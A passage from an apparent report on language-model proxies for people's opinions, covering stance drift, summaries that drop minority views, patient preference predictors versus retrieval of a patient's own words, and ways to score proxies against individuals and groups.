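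Complete reversals were rarer, occurring in 1.8% of GPT-5.4's runs and 18% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Liu and colleagues suspect models have trouble with negation and with propositions that call for a ban. They also think models may mistake a cautious argument, which admits the other side has a point, for an opposing one.

The right-hand column of the table comes from the only remedy that helped much, which combined *reflection* with medium reasoning effort. Reflection tells the model to compare its draft with the intended stance, or its reading with the argument, and revise if they don't match. Alone, it raised the average only to 61.3%, or 63.7% when the model took the perspective of an impartial reviewer. It also increased the share of "agree" messages that came out as disagreement from 7.6% to 25.2%. Adding medium reasoning effort removed nearly all of those reversals and brought the average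 to 77.5%, though neutral positions survived less often than before. The researchers didn't report results for extra reasoning without the reflection prompt, so it isn't clear whether the prompt was still useful.

Nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on whether society should abandon AI, to test whether the drift comes from the model's writing or its reading. Most readers took all 20 of the arguments meant to express "agree" as disagreement, so the model had already made the error when it wrote them. The arguments meant to express "disagree" did so, but GPT-5.4 read them as "disagree strongly". Individual readers matched the majority label 74% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4. The comparison slightly favours people, since each reader's own vote counted toward the majority, and it covers only one rather provocative proposition.

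The test is also strict. It is hard to write 100 words in favour of a fuel tax that convey "agree" rather than "agree strongly", and the study has no human-written arguments for comparison. Real letters often contain more clues, such as "I could live with three storeys".

Models do well at identifying whether real comments support or oppose a policy. Najera, Moon and colleagues (*When Models Disagree*, 2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept federal food benefits. On 150 comments that the researchers had classified themselves, the models identified support or opposition correctly 91–96% of the time. The models disagreed much more about the commenters' reasons. When each model named the main argument in its own words, all four gave equivalent answers for only 1.4% of the comments. When they chose from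 a fixed list of 17 categories, all four agreed on 30%, and their accuracy on the 150 comments ranged from 41% to 70%.

Many of these differences are reasonable. A convenience-store worker objected to minimum stock levels because perishable food would spoil. Some models labelled this a burden on small stores and others labelled it wasted inventory, and the comment supports both. But an official who sees only the first label may offer small stores a grant, while one who sees only the second may relax the rule for fresh food. Najera and colleagues argue that the fixed list hides such disagreement without resolving it, and that people should read the comments on which models differ. Their results also show why a high score for direction is weak evidence that a proxy describes people's reasons accurately.

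### Summaries of many opinions

A council that summarizes hundreds of letters has to leave things out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examines whose opinions get lost. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten questions, covering topics such as tipping, tariffs and health insurance. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then judged a model's summary of other people's opinions, including how well it reflected their own perspective.

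The researchers trained a small model on these judgments to score far more summaries than people could read. They used it to evaluate 18 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries improved as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, and then stopped improving.

For two of the ten questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries were less representative of those who said yes, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content across all ten questions. Summaries represented these opinions less well too, with scores about 0.036 lower than for the rest, while scores for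 randomly chosen opinions differed from the rest by only 0.001.

These gaps are consistent but fairly small. A gap of 0.036 on the rescaled ratings corresponds to about 0.3 points on the five-point scale that people used. Some gap is unavoidable, since a short summary can't include every detail, such as one participant's use of AI to help brew kombucha. The scores also come from a model whose ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48, although general-purpose language models did worse.

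The two kinds of minority opinion hardly overlapped. Many people who felt they were in the minority had written fairly ordinary things, often with a lot of uncertainty, such as that they needed more data before judging the tariffs. Those with unusual arguments often didn't know their arguments were unusual. A builder who protects only rare arguments would therefore miss people who are unsure. Liu and colleagues found that models often turn neutral positions into opinions, so "I don't know yet" may be one of the hardest positions to preserve through a chain of models.

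### A line-by-line check

Someone with the original document can catch most of these errors in a few minutes. Suppose the assistant restates the letter from the 74-year-old beside the depot as "A resident strongly opposes the redevelopment, wants clearer rules on height to protect the area's character, and cites studies of overshadowing." Hardly any of this is in the letter, though it sounds like a fair summary of a planning objection.

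| Check | The letter | The restatement | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: what does the writer ask for? | Nothing above two storeys | Clearer rules on height | Replaces a limit with a procedural request |
| Direction: for, against or for a change? | A limit on the building | Opposes the redevelopment | Turns a condition into a rejection |
| Strength: how firmly? | A plain request | "Strongly" | Adds force |
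| Reason: why? | Shade on the garden | The area's character | Substitutes a more common objection |
| Evidence: how does the writer know? | Their own garden | Studies | Invents a source |

The reader should first copy out the words from the letter that support each part of the restatement. A part with no supporting words is an addition. Then the reader should go through the letter and check that each of its points appears in the restatement, because the first pass can't reveal omissions. A better version would be "One resident asks the council to allow nothing above two storeys, because a taller building would shade their garden."

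Strength is the hardest line to judge, since anyone who has just read the letter will tend to hear its tone in the restatement. A colleague who hasn't seen the letter can help by reading the restatement and rating how strongly the writer feels on the same five-point scale. Asking the same model again is a weak substitute, because GPT-5.4 often read moderate arguments as strong ones. If the colleague's rating doesn't fit the letter, the safest fix is to quote the resident.

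With hundreds of letters, nobody will check every line, but the reader can pick some of the most unusual and some of the most hesitant and look for each in the summary.

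## Quoting the record or predicting an answer

Quoting the resident's letter directly doesn't exaggerate their view or change their reasons, but it can only answer questions the resident wrote about. The resident asked for no buildings above two storeys but didn't mention a five-storey block at the far end of the site, so someone has to either predict their view of one or admit that the letter doesn't give it.

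The builder of a stand-in therefore has to choose between showing what people said and generating what they would say. Bioethicists have debated this choice in the most detail, because doctors face it whenever a patient can't communicate and has left no *advance directive* (a written instruction about future treatment). The family then usually has to use *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as the patient would have.

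### How well relatives predict

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that compared patients' treatment choices in hypothetical scenarios with their surrogates' predictions. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them. Discussion may not have helped because the surrogates remembered it badly or because it had not covered the scenario. A written record would help only with the first problem.

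The 68% is also less impressive than it looks. If 68% of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who always guessed "refuse" would be right just as often without knowing anything about them.

### Two kinds of predictor

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* based on this kind of regularity. Researchers would ask a large sample of people what they would want in various medical situations, and record traits such as age, sex and religion. A statistical model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's preferences from the patient's traits. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) lists the three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the estimate: an aid to discussion, a weak default that stands unless a surrogate objects, or a strong default that stands unless there are compelling reasons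 to think it contradicts the patient's values.

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first version to use machine learning, with data from 1,811 people in a Swiss survey on ageing. It predicted whether each person would want doctors to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, one on data health records are likely to contain, and one on richer information about preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models beat the participants' own partners. Comparing the models with these partners is fairer than comparing them with the 68%, which comes from different questions.

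Critics objected that these predictions rely on other people's choices. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own digital footprint, such as emails, social media posts and health records. The builder could add questionnaires that the patient answered while well, or relatives' accounts of the patient's wishes. The builder could also give medical material more weight than shopping history by training on it more times. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to decide, and how sure they would be.

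This is still a proposal. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) reported that no AI surrogate had reached clinical practice. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues were still working on their prototype in April 2026, according to their paper *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). The paper also clarifies that the predictor should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen otherwise. For example, it shouldn't reject an intravenous drug just because the patient had a morbid fear of needles. A quotation alone couldn't settle that kind of question, because someone has to decide which of the patient's statements reflect their values and which reflect the fear.

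### The case for quoting

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor (the "P4") fails whatever the record contains. If the record includes passages that bear directly on the decision, the family could read those instead. A prediction would add nothing and would leave out the date, the recipient and the tone. If there are no such passages, the model still gives an answer, based on patterns learned from other people. It then does the same job as Rid and Wendler's predictor but appears personal. The family can't tell which situation they are in, because fine-tuning spreads the patient's text across the model's weights.

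Marchegiani illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if life support saved her. Suppose she had messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". A predictor would probably predict that she would refuse life support, but the message is better evidence because her family can see that it was recent and part of a serious conversation. If Alice had never written anything related, the predictor might give an equally confident answer that she wanted life support.

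In the most realistic version, Alice's record is inconsistent. For most of her life, she belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said she agreed. Recently she told a friend she had doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A fine-tuned model would probably favour the old view, simply because more text supports it.

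Some evidence suggests that models fall back on generic answers in this way. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's answers to personality questionnaires from text they had written. Many predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's defaults, though the average error could still be low, as with the Columbia twins. GPT-4 captured some individual differences, but only for certain traits.

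Marchegiani's alternative is a *patient preference retriever*. It uses *vector search*, which compares the meaning of the question with that of every passage in the record and returns the closest matches. A doctor would ask whether Alice would want life support, and the retriever would show passages in her own words for and against it, each with a date, a source and a link to the original. Her family and doctors would then weigh these passages.

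The date of a document matters because people's preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Ahmad uses the term "frozen self" for the error of presenting someone's outdated values as current. A quotation can be as outdated as a prediction, but its date at least shows readers how old it is.

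The main drawback of quoting the record is the loss of privacy. A search for someone's views on ventilators could reveal an affair, and the messages also contain the words of friends who never agreed to share them. Marchegiani concedes that the retriever exposes more than a predictor would, and suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first. The planner has a smaller version of this problem, because removing the name from a letter doesn't hide its writer if the quotation mentions being 74 and having a garden that backs onto the depot.

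### Selecting passages is also a judgment

Retrieving quotations also involves inference. Marchegiani's mock-up of the results for Alice lists three pieces of evidence that she might refuse treatment, including her registration as an organ donor, and three that she might want it, including her statement "My faith is a big part of who I am." Neither of these examples mentions life support. Many organ donors would want every available treatment, and some religious people would refuse it. Someone had to infer what each item implied, which is easy to miss because the quotations are genuine.

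The number of items on each side can also mislead. If Alice's record contained sixty messages in favour of life support and three against, showing three of each would make her look evenly split, while showing the six closest matches might leave out her doubts. A retriever should therefore report how many relevant passages it found on each side, to whom she wrote them, and which accounts it searched. A reader would learn much more from knowing that she wrote the sixty to her family and the three to the friend she trusted than from the totals alone.

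### Evidence that no single passage states

Marchegiani's argument covers records that state a preference and records that contain nothing relevant, but many records fall in between. Earp and colleagues originally suggested that a model could infer "the underlying structure of an individual's preferences" from the full range of what a person wrote. Suppose a patient never mentioned ventilators, but twice chose a treatment with a quick recovery over one with better odds of survival, and often wrote that they hated depending on others. Together, these clues might support a conclusion about ventilators that the patient never stated.

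The combined strength of several clues depends on whether they are independent. Suppose each clue is twice as common among people who would refuse a ventilator as among people who would accept one. Starting from even odds, four independent clues raise the odds of refusal to 2⁴ = 16 to 1, or 94%. But if all four are messages from the same bad week, they amount to little more than one clue, and the odds are closer to 2 to 1, or 67%. A family or a model reading four quotations could easily confuse the two cases.

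The "twice as common" in this calculation has to come from knowledge of other people. Marchegiani is right that a predictor relies on such knowledge when the record doesn't settle the question, but so does a daughter who reads the messages and thinks "nobody who wrote this would want a ventilator". Any step from indirect evidence to a choice requires generalising about people, so avoiding generalisations would mean ignoring indirect evidence. The better reason to prefer retrieval is that the reader can see the passages and the generalisation separately, and reject the generalisation if it doesn't fit the patient.

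*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) shows that a person's choices can contain useful information that a language model fails to use. The researchers gave models 20 of a person's decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, then had them predict the person's other decisions. The examples hardly improved the models' predictions, but a small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was correct about 82% of the time, or 76% in a version of the task that allowed for indecision. Together, the decisions revealed a lot about the person's priorities, which were not stated in any one of them. This is a favourable case for prediction because all the decisions were of the same kind, whereas Alice's family faces a decision that she never made.

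Earp and colleagues' 2026 paper gives an example of how a predictor could explain its prediction. It might cite an email of June 6, 1990, in which John told Jack that he would never want to be kept alive in the condition of Jack's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. That email would be a good reason if it exists, but a fine-tuned model could write the same sentence without any such email. Checking that the email exists requires retrieval, so the two designs work best in sequence, with a search for passages first and then an inference that cites them.

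### What a long interview adds

Earp and colleagues also draw on the interview study mentioned earlier, which used much richer material than old emails. Park and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 people in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, on topics from childhood and career to immigration policy. A language model then predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. The 85% given earlier is the model's agreement with the person's real answers, divided by the person's agreement with their own answers two weeks later. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives 86% for agents that used both interviews and surveys.

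These figures are ratios of a twin's accuracy to the human benchmark, not the share of answers it gets right. The same paper reports that another set of twins, built from more than 500 survey answers per person, was 71.7% accurate, about 87.7% of the human benchmark. So a twin that scores 85% on the ratio probably gets many more than 15% of the answers wrong. Some of those errors are unavoidable because people change their own answers.

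Marchegiani, who gives the figure as 84%, replies that the study doesn't support fine-tuning, because Park and colleagues put the whole transcript in the model's prompt. Years of messages might not fit in a prompt, and a builder would then have to select passages, which is another argument for retrieval. Selection may even improve predictions. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small model predicted people's answers to product-pricing questions from either the full survey transcript or a condensed profile that the researchers' method had learned for that task. With the profile, accuracy rose from 57% to 62% in one round of questions and from 56% to 63% in another.

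An interviewer can also ask follow-up questions, which nobody can do with an old email. But someone who has two hours with a patient could ask directly about ventilators. Funer and Hempeler argue that a deliberate statement should count for more than even a very accurate prediction. The statement is direct evidence of what the person wanted. Unlike a prediction, it is also an act of self-determination, in which the person makes a decision for the future.

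Nobody can foresee every situation, though, so a recorded interview would still be useful alongside a directive. If the patient explains why they fear dependence, their family can read the transcript and apply that reason to a treatment the directive doesn't mention, without needing a simulation.

### Whether a stated wish changes the answer

A model can quote a patient's wishes and then largely ignore them. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two medical cases, one about cancer and one about heart disease. Each prompt ended with either a short statement from the patient, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life, or a note that the patient had stated no preferences. The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

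| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |

All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time. But switching from Gemini to GPT-5.2 changed the rating by 1.5 points, more than the average effect of the patient's words on any of the models. Having GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before reasoning about the case did not make its ratings more responsive to them.

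This was a small pilot with one run per condition, and the models rated their own recommendations. It also isn't clear how much a recommendation should change, since the medical facts may leave little room for preference. Even so, a phrase like "given the patient's wish to avoid machines" is no evidence that the wish had any effect. A builder can test for an effect by replacing the quotation with its opposite and running the model again. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't base it on the quotation.

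A proxy can also influence the person it represents. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2026), Sim, Quek and colleagues held workshops in which 15 people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over, trained a proxy based on GPT-4o. Participants told the proxy about their daily lives, their goals for care, and how much pain or cost they would accept for a longer life. In each of five scenarios, they decided whether they would want CPR and then read the proxy's recommendation and reasons.

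Participants said they agreed with the proxy in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. But in nine of those cases, they had first chosen the opposite of what the proxy recommended, then switched to its recommendation. The proxy therefore matched their first choice in only 56 cases, or 75%. Giving everyone the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53, although nobody could have known those answers in advance. With so few people, the proxy's lead of three cases could easily be due to chance.

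The nine reversals may have come from useful reflection, or the proxy may just have been persuasive. These participants could at least argue with it, but an incapacitated patient can't and a tired relative might not. So it is safer to let a family read the quotations and form a view before they see any inference.

Training a proxy while a person is well also has a more promising use. Earp and colleagues mention Ballantyne and Style's proposal that a predictor could draft the person's advance directive, which the person would then correct and approve. Once approved, the draft would be the person's own statement, and a retriever could later quote it.

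### A procedure for mixing the two

The following order combines retrieval and prediction while keeping them apart on the page.

1. **Retrieve.** Search for passages on both sides of the question, and record what the search covered. Include related topics, because someone who never mentioned ventilators may have written about a parent's last illness.
2. **Sort by source.** Separate text by the person from text about them, and put deliberate statements on the exact question ahead of passing remarks. Note the date and the audience of each.
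3. **Quote.** Show the passages word for word, with enough of the surrounding text to reveal a joke or a condition. Software can check automatically that each quotation appears in the original.
4. **State the gap, then infer.** Write down what the passages leave open before the model tries to fill it, for example "She refused a ventilator for a terminal illness, but this injury is not terminal."
5. **Label each inference.** Say which passages it rests on and which generalisation connects them to the answer. If it rests only on what similar people want, say that instead.
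6. **Abstain when support is thin.** Report that the record doesn't answer the question, and say who might be able to.

How much support is enough depends on which mistake is worse. Ahmad points out that a wrong decision not to resuscitate is irreversible, while doctors and family can still review a decision to treat. Let p be the probability that the patient would refuse treatment, and suppose that wrongly withholding it is c times as bad as wrongly giving it. Withholding then has the lower expected harm only if

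p > c / (1 + c)

If c is 9, the threshold is 90%. An inference with a 70% probability of being right falls well short, even though a typical relative is about as accurate. The formula also assumes that the probability is reliable, which is hard to establish for a patient nobody can ask.

Abstaining has a downside, especially for patients who have no family. Earp and colleagues argue that even a predictor no more accurate than a relative would give these patients some say in their care. A stand-in could partly meet this need by reporting a population estimate under its own heading, such as "About 70% of people of this age refuse this treatment; we found nothing about this patient's own view." Doctors could use that figure without mistaking it for the patient's wish.

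For the depot, the planner's stand-in might report:

| Question | Report | Label |
|---|---|---|
| What height does the resident behind the depot want? | "Nothing above two storeys" (letter to the council, April) | Quoted |
| Would this resident accept five storeys at the far end? | Possibly. The letter objects to shade, and the shadow study predicts less of it. The letter doesn't say whether being overlooked also matters. | Inferred from the letter and the study |
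| Would this resident want a new crossing? | Many older people value safer crossings. The letter doesn't mention traffic. | Inferred from people in general |
| What do the tenants next door want? | The search found no text by them. | No answer |

The builder shouldn't rely on the model to produce the last row, because models in the synthetic polls described earlier almost never answered "don't know". A simple rule in the surrounding software works better. If the search finds no text by the tenants, the software prints "no answer" without sending the question to the model. The planner can then ask the tenants in person.

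## Scoring a proxy against the people it represents

Two of the answers in the planner's report are inferences, and a councillor might ask how often such inferences are right. The usual test is to have a proxy predict the answers of people who can also answer for themselves, then compare the two. The result depends heavily on the scoring method, and the most common one can favour a proxy that captures none of the differences between people.

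### Why a high accuracy figure can mean little

Suppose three residents rate the three-storey plan 40, 50 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. On this scale, the accuracy measure used for the Columbia twins is 100 minus the average gap between the proxy's predictions and the residents' ratings. A proxy that predicts 50 for everyone is off by 10, 0 and 10 points, or 6.7 on average, so its accuracy is 93.3. The table compares it with two other proxies.

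| Proxy | Its answers | Accuracy | Average answer | Correlation with the residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for all | 50, 50, 50 | 93.3 | Correct | None, since its answers never vary |
| Reversed | 60, 50, 40 | 86.7 | Correct | −1 |
| Exaggerated | 20, 50, 80 | 86.7 | Correct | +1 |

The reversed proxy ranks the keenest resident as the most reluctant. The exaggerating proxy puts all three residents in the right order, so a planner deciding which one to visit first would want to use it. But its accuracy is the same as the reversed proxy's and lower than that of the proxy that doesn't distinguish between the residents.

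### Three levels of fidelity

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate three ways in which a proxy's answers to a question can match people's.

- *Item-mean fidelity* means that the proxy's average answer matches the people's average, which is called the item mean.
- *Distributional fidelity* means that the proxy's answers also spread around that average as people's do, with the same shape.
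- *Individual fidelity* means that each person's predicted departure from the average also matches that person's own.

In the example, the proxy that always says 50 has only item-mean fidelity. The reversed proxy also has distributional fidelity, because a chart of its answers would be identical to a chart of the residents' answers, even though it assigns those answers to the wrong people.

Few studies test the third level. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on using language models in place of human respondents. Of the 52 empirical papers that supported the idea, 35 tested only averages or similar group-level results, 11 tested distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six checked whether predicting the average for everyone would have scored as well. One of them is the interview study that produced the 85% figure in the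 previous section, and that figure is hard to interpret without this check.

To see what a proxy has to get right about a person, it helps to split an answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + general tendency + question-specific view + noise

Suppose the street's average rating of a five-storey block is 45. One resident usually rates proposals 5 points higher than the neighbours do, but likes this one 25 points less than that habit would predict. On the day of the survey, the resident happens to answer 3 points higher than usual. The recorded answer is 45 + 5 − 25 + 3 = 28. Ahn and colleagues call the +5 the *person signal* and the −25 the *person-by-item signal*.

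No proxy can predict the noise, so the noise limits how well any proxy can do. Researchers can measure it by asking people the same questions twice. This happened in Twin-2K-500, a survey of 2,058 people, with a gap of about four weeks. Across 49 questions, people's departures from the average on the two occasions correlated at 0.612. If the two answers share a stable part and have unrelated noise of equal size, that correlation equals

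stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance)

So 61.2% of the variation in people's departures from the average was stable. A perfect proxy could explain at most that much, and this limit is the *test-retest ceiling* for the survey. A person's own earlier answer explains only about 37% of the variation in later answers (0.612²), because the earlier answer contains noise too.

Of the 61.2 points, 54.8 came from question-specific views and only 6.4 from general tendencies. Knowing that a resident is usually agreeable would therefore help very little in predicting how they differ from their neighbours on a particular proposal.

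### How much of a person the models recover

Ahn and colleagues scored models from four earlier projects. Two used the Columbia digital twins to predict answers to the Twin-2K-500 questions and the later mega-study. The third used GPT-3 to predict answers to the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), a political survey. The fourth used Socrates, a model fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments and tested on 40 others.

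The baseline predicted each person's answer as the average of other participants' answers to the same question, with no information about the person.

| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Personal deviation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
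| Social science experiments | Socrates | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline won in all four. Each row uses its own definition of accuracy, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

The last column is the squared correlation between the person's answers and the model's after subtracting the human average from both. Squaring removes the sign, so the reversed proxy from the first example would score 100%. A builder should therefore report the unsquared correlation too. Here its size is between about 0.14 and 0.33, and Ahn and colleagues report that it is positive for the two sets of Columbia twins.

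The models pick up a real but small signal about individuals. When the researchers gave each mega-study participant another participant's predictions, the share explained fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04% in 10,000 tries. In the ANES data, nearly all of the signal came from questions about party and ideology. GPT-3 explained 21% of the deviation on ideology but 0.05% on patriotism.

The baseline is useful for interpreting the score, even though the comparison is a little unfair. The baseline needs other people's answers to the same question, and the model doesn't. Some researchers leave out such baselines for that reason, and the planner, who has no survey of the street, couldn't compute this one. But predicting the same answer for everyone scores 76.9, so an accuracy of 75.8 can't show that a twin captures what is particular to the person it represents.

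Most of what the model missed in Twin-2K-500 was stable across people's repeated answers, not noise. The model explained 5.3% of the variation in answers, out of a possible 61.2%. It recovered about a third of people's general tendencies and a tenth of their question-specific views, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58% of those views.

The model recovered roughly a quarter of the question-specific signal on ten questions about people's own support for policies, but less than a hundredth on 29 questions unrelated to policy, even though people's views on those were nearly as stable. A housing proposal is closer to the policy questions, which is mildly encouraging for the planner.

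### Richer personas, newer models and fine-tuning

More information about each person helped somewhat. In the mega-study, GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 explained 0.1% of personal deviation with no persona, 2.2% with demographic traits and 4.4% with the person's full survey record. At the default temperature, the full record gave 3.1%, and other models with the same record did about as well (2.2% for GPT-5, 2.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.4% for a DeepSeek model). Stronger models have come out since, so these results may not hold for current models.

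The records contained more predictive information than the models used. From the same records, ridge regression, a standard statistical method, explained 9.0% in the mega-study and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500. It had an advantage because it could learn how the records relate to the answers to each question from other participants' answers. Still, the result suggests that adding more pages to a persona isn't the only way to improve a proxy.

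Ahn and colleagues also compared two fine-tuned models with their untuned versions.

| Measure | Mega-study | Twin-2K-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the model's and people's average answers | 0.77 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.29 |
| Average error in those averages, in points | 8.6 → 20.3 | 11.5 → 11.8 |
| Spread of answers, compared with people's | 63% → 93% | 58% → 72% |
| Question-specific signal recovered, in percentage points | 4.3 → 1.7 | 5.7 → 0.5 |

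Fine-tuning made the answers look more human because they varied more, but the added variation didn't match how the real people differed from each other. A builder who checked only the spread of answers would have counted this as a success.

Socrates had a different problem in that it explained less personal deviation on new experiments than on those in its training data. A version trained to reproduce people's answers fell from 7.6% to 0.7%. The version in the earlier table fell from 3.7% to 1.8%, about the same as an untuned GPT-4o mini on the new experiments.

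Neither result shows that fine-tuning must fail. The mega-study's fine-tuned model also followed instructions less well, and two other versions of it had much smaller errors in their averages. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with answers from just 74 people in a South Korean survey about COVID-19 claims. The models predicted how well 1,392 other people told true claims from false ones. The best fine-tuned model's predictions correlated with people's real scores at 0.37, compared with 0.31 for the best prompt. But the prompt had the smaller average error, at 0.58 points against 0.61. So the choice depends on whether the user needs to know who is better at spotting false claims or roughly how good each person is.

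### Baselines from traits and from the model itself

A builder can also use stronger baselines than the overall average. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a *demographic lookup*, which gives the most common answer among real people with the same traits. The models were given only demographic traits. On ten questions from a US attitudes survey, the lookup was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only tied with it. A simple regression on the same traits was right 62.2% of the time. On questions about values in 63 countries, the lookup was right 38.8% of the time and the models were right 17–28% of the time.

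If a proxy draws on documents, the most useful baseline is the same model without them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* made this comparison with people's Facebook posts and found that the posts did not consistently improve predictions of personality scores. Giving the models more posts did not reliably reduce the error either.

The same study measured the models' accuracy separately for people with low, middling and high trait scores. The models did better in the middle, as one would expect from predictions that tend to stay near the average. Most people are near the middle, so an average over everyone hides the larger errors at the extremes. In the depot case, the residents with unusually strong views may be the ones who appeal against the plan, so the planner would want to see the prediction errors for those residents separately.

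### When only the group matters

Many decisions don't require a proxy to get each person's answer right. If the council wants to know what share of the street would accept three storeys, the proxy can assign answers to the wrong households as long as the totals are right.

Models do much better at this. In the US survey, Chen and colleagues asked each model for the probability of every answer instead of a single choice, and compared the resulting distributions with people's. They used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those with no answers in common. The models scored between 0.011 and 0.023. When the same models gave a single answer for each person, they scored between 0.056 and 0.090, so how a builder asks the question can matter more than which model they use.

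A proxy can have a low divergence and still make a serious omission. Suppose 60% of the street accepts three storeys, 35% objects and 5% is undecided, while the proxy reports 65%, 35% and 0%. The divergence is only 0.026, although the proxy leaves out every undecided resident. The *chi-square statistic* is more sensitive to this error because it divides each squared gap by the number of people expected to give that answer, so errors on rare answers count for more. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the proxy scores 0.97 with the first measure (1 minus the divergence) and 0.16 with the second (1/(1 + χ²), for 100 residents).

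*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found the same pattern in surveys of security experts, where models consistently looked closer to the experts under Jensen–Shannon than under chi-square. A builder should choose the measure before seeing the results and list the error for each answer beside it.

Both measures ignore the order of the answers. If the real answer is "agree", they penalize a proxy as much for predicting "strongly agree" as for predicting "strongly disagree". The *earth mover's distance* accounts for order by counting how many steps along the scale the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones.

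#### Calibration

A proxy that gives probabilities should also be *calibrated*, meaning that when it gives an answer a 70% chance, people choose that answer about 70% of the time. Suppose 70% of residents favour a crossing. One proxy gives each resident a 70% chance of favouring it, and another gives each a 99% chance. Both pick "in favour" for everyone, so both are right 70% of the time, but only the first is calibrated.

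The *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, distinguishes the two proxies. Lower is better, and the first proxy averages 0.42 while the overconfident one averages 0.59. In Chen and colleagues' US data, the models scored 0.52–0.62 and the demographic lookup scored 0.50. Good calibration doesn't mean a proxy represents individuals faithfully, though, because the first proxy is perfectly calibrated and gives the same probabilities for everyone.

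#### Error by subgroup

To compare tenants with homeowners, the builder needs a separate distribution of answers for each group. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) builds each group's distribution from survey answers weighted to match the population, and pairs it with the model's simulated answers for the same group.

A proxy's estimate of the difference between groups also needs its own score. If a proxy puts support 5 points too high among tenants and 5 points too low among homeowners, each error may look tolerable, but the gap between the groups is off by 10 points. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) recommends reporting the error and uncertainty of that gap, along with the precision within each group.

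Chen and colleagues measured how strongly each trait predicts people's answers by the share of variation in those answers that lies between groups rather than within them. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. On gender roles, the figures were about 10% and 60–69%.

Such errors can change a decision. When the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find the group with the most extreme view on a question, it picked the wrong group half the time in the US data and 72% of the time in the international data. Some of those mistakes would matter little because the real groups barely differed. It is worse when the model shows a large division that isn't there, as it did in 28% of the international comparisons, putting groups at least 25 points apart when the real groups were within 10 points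 of each other.

### The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework

The Collective Intelligence Project proposes a standard test for group proxies in *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*. The organisation judges models against the answers people gave in Global Dialogues, its series of online deliberations with participants from more than 70 countries.

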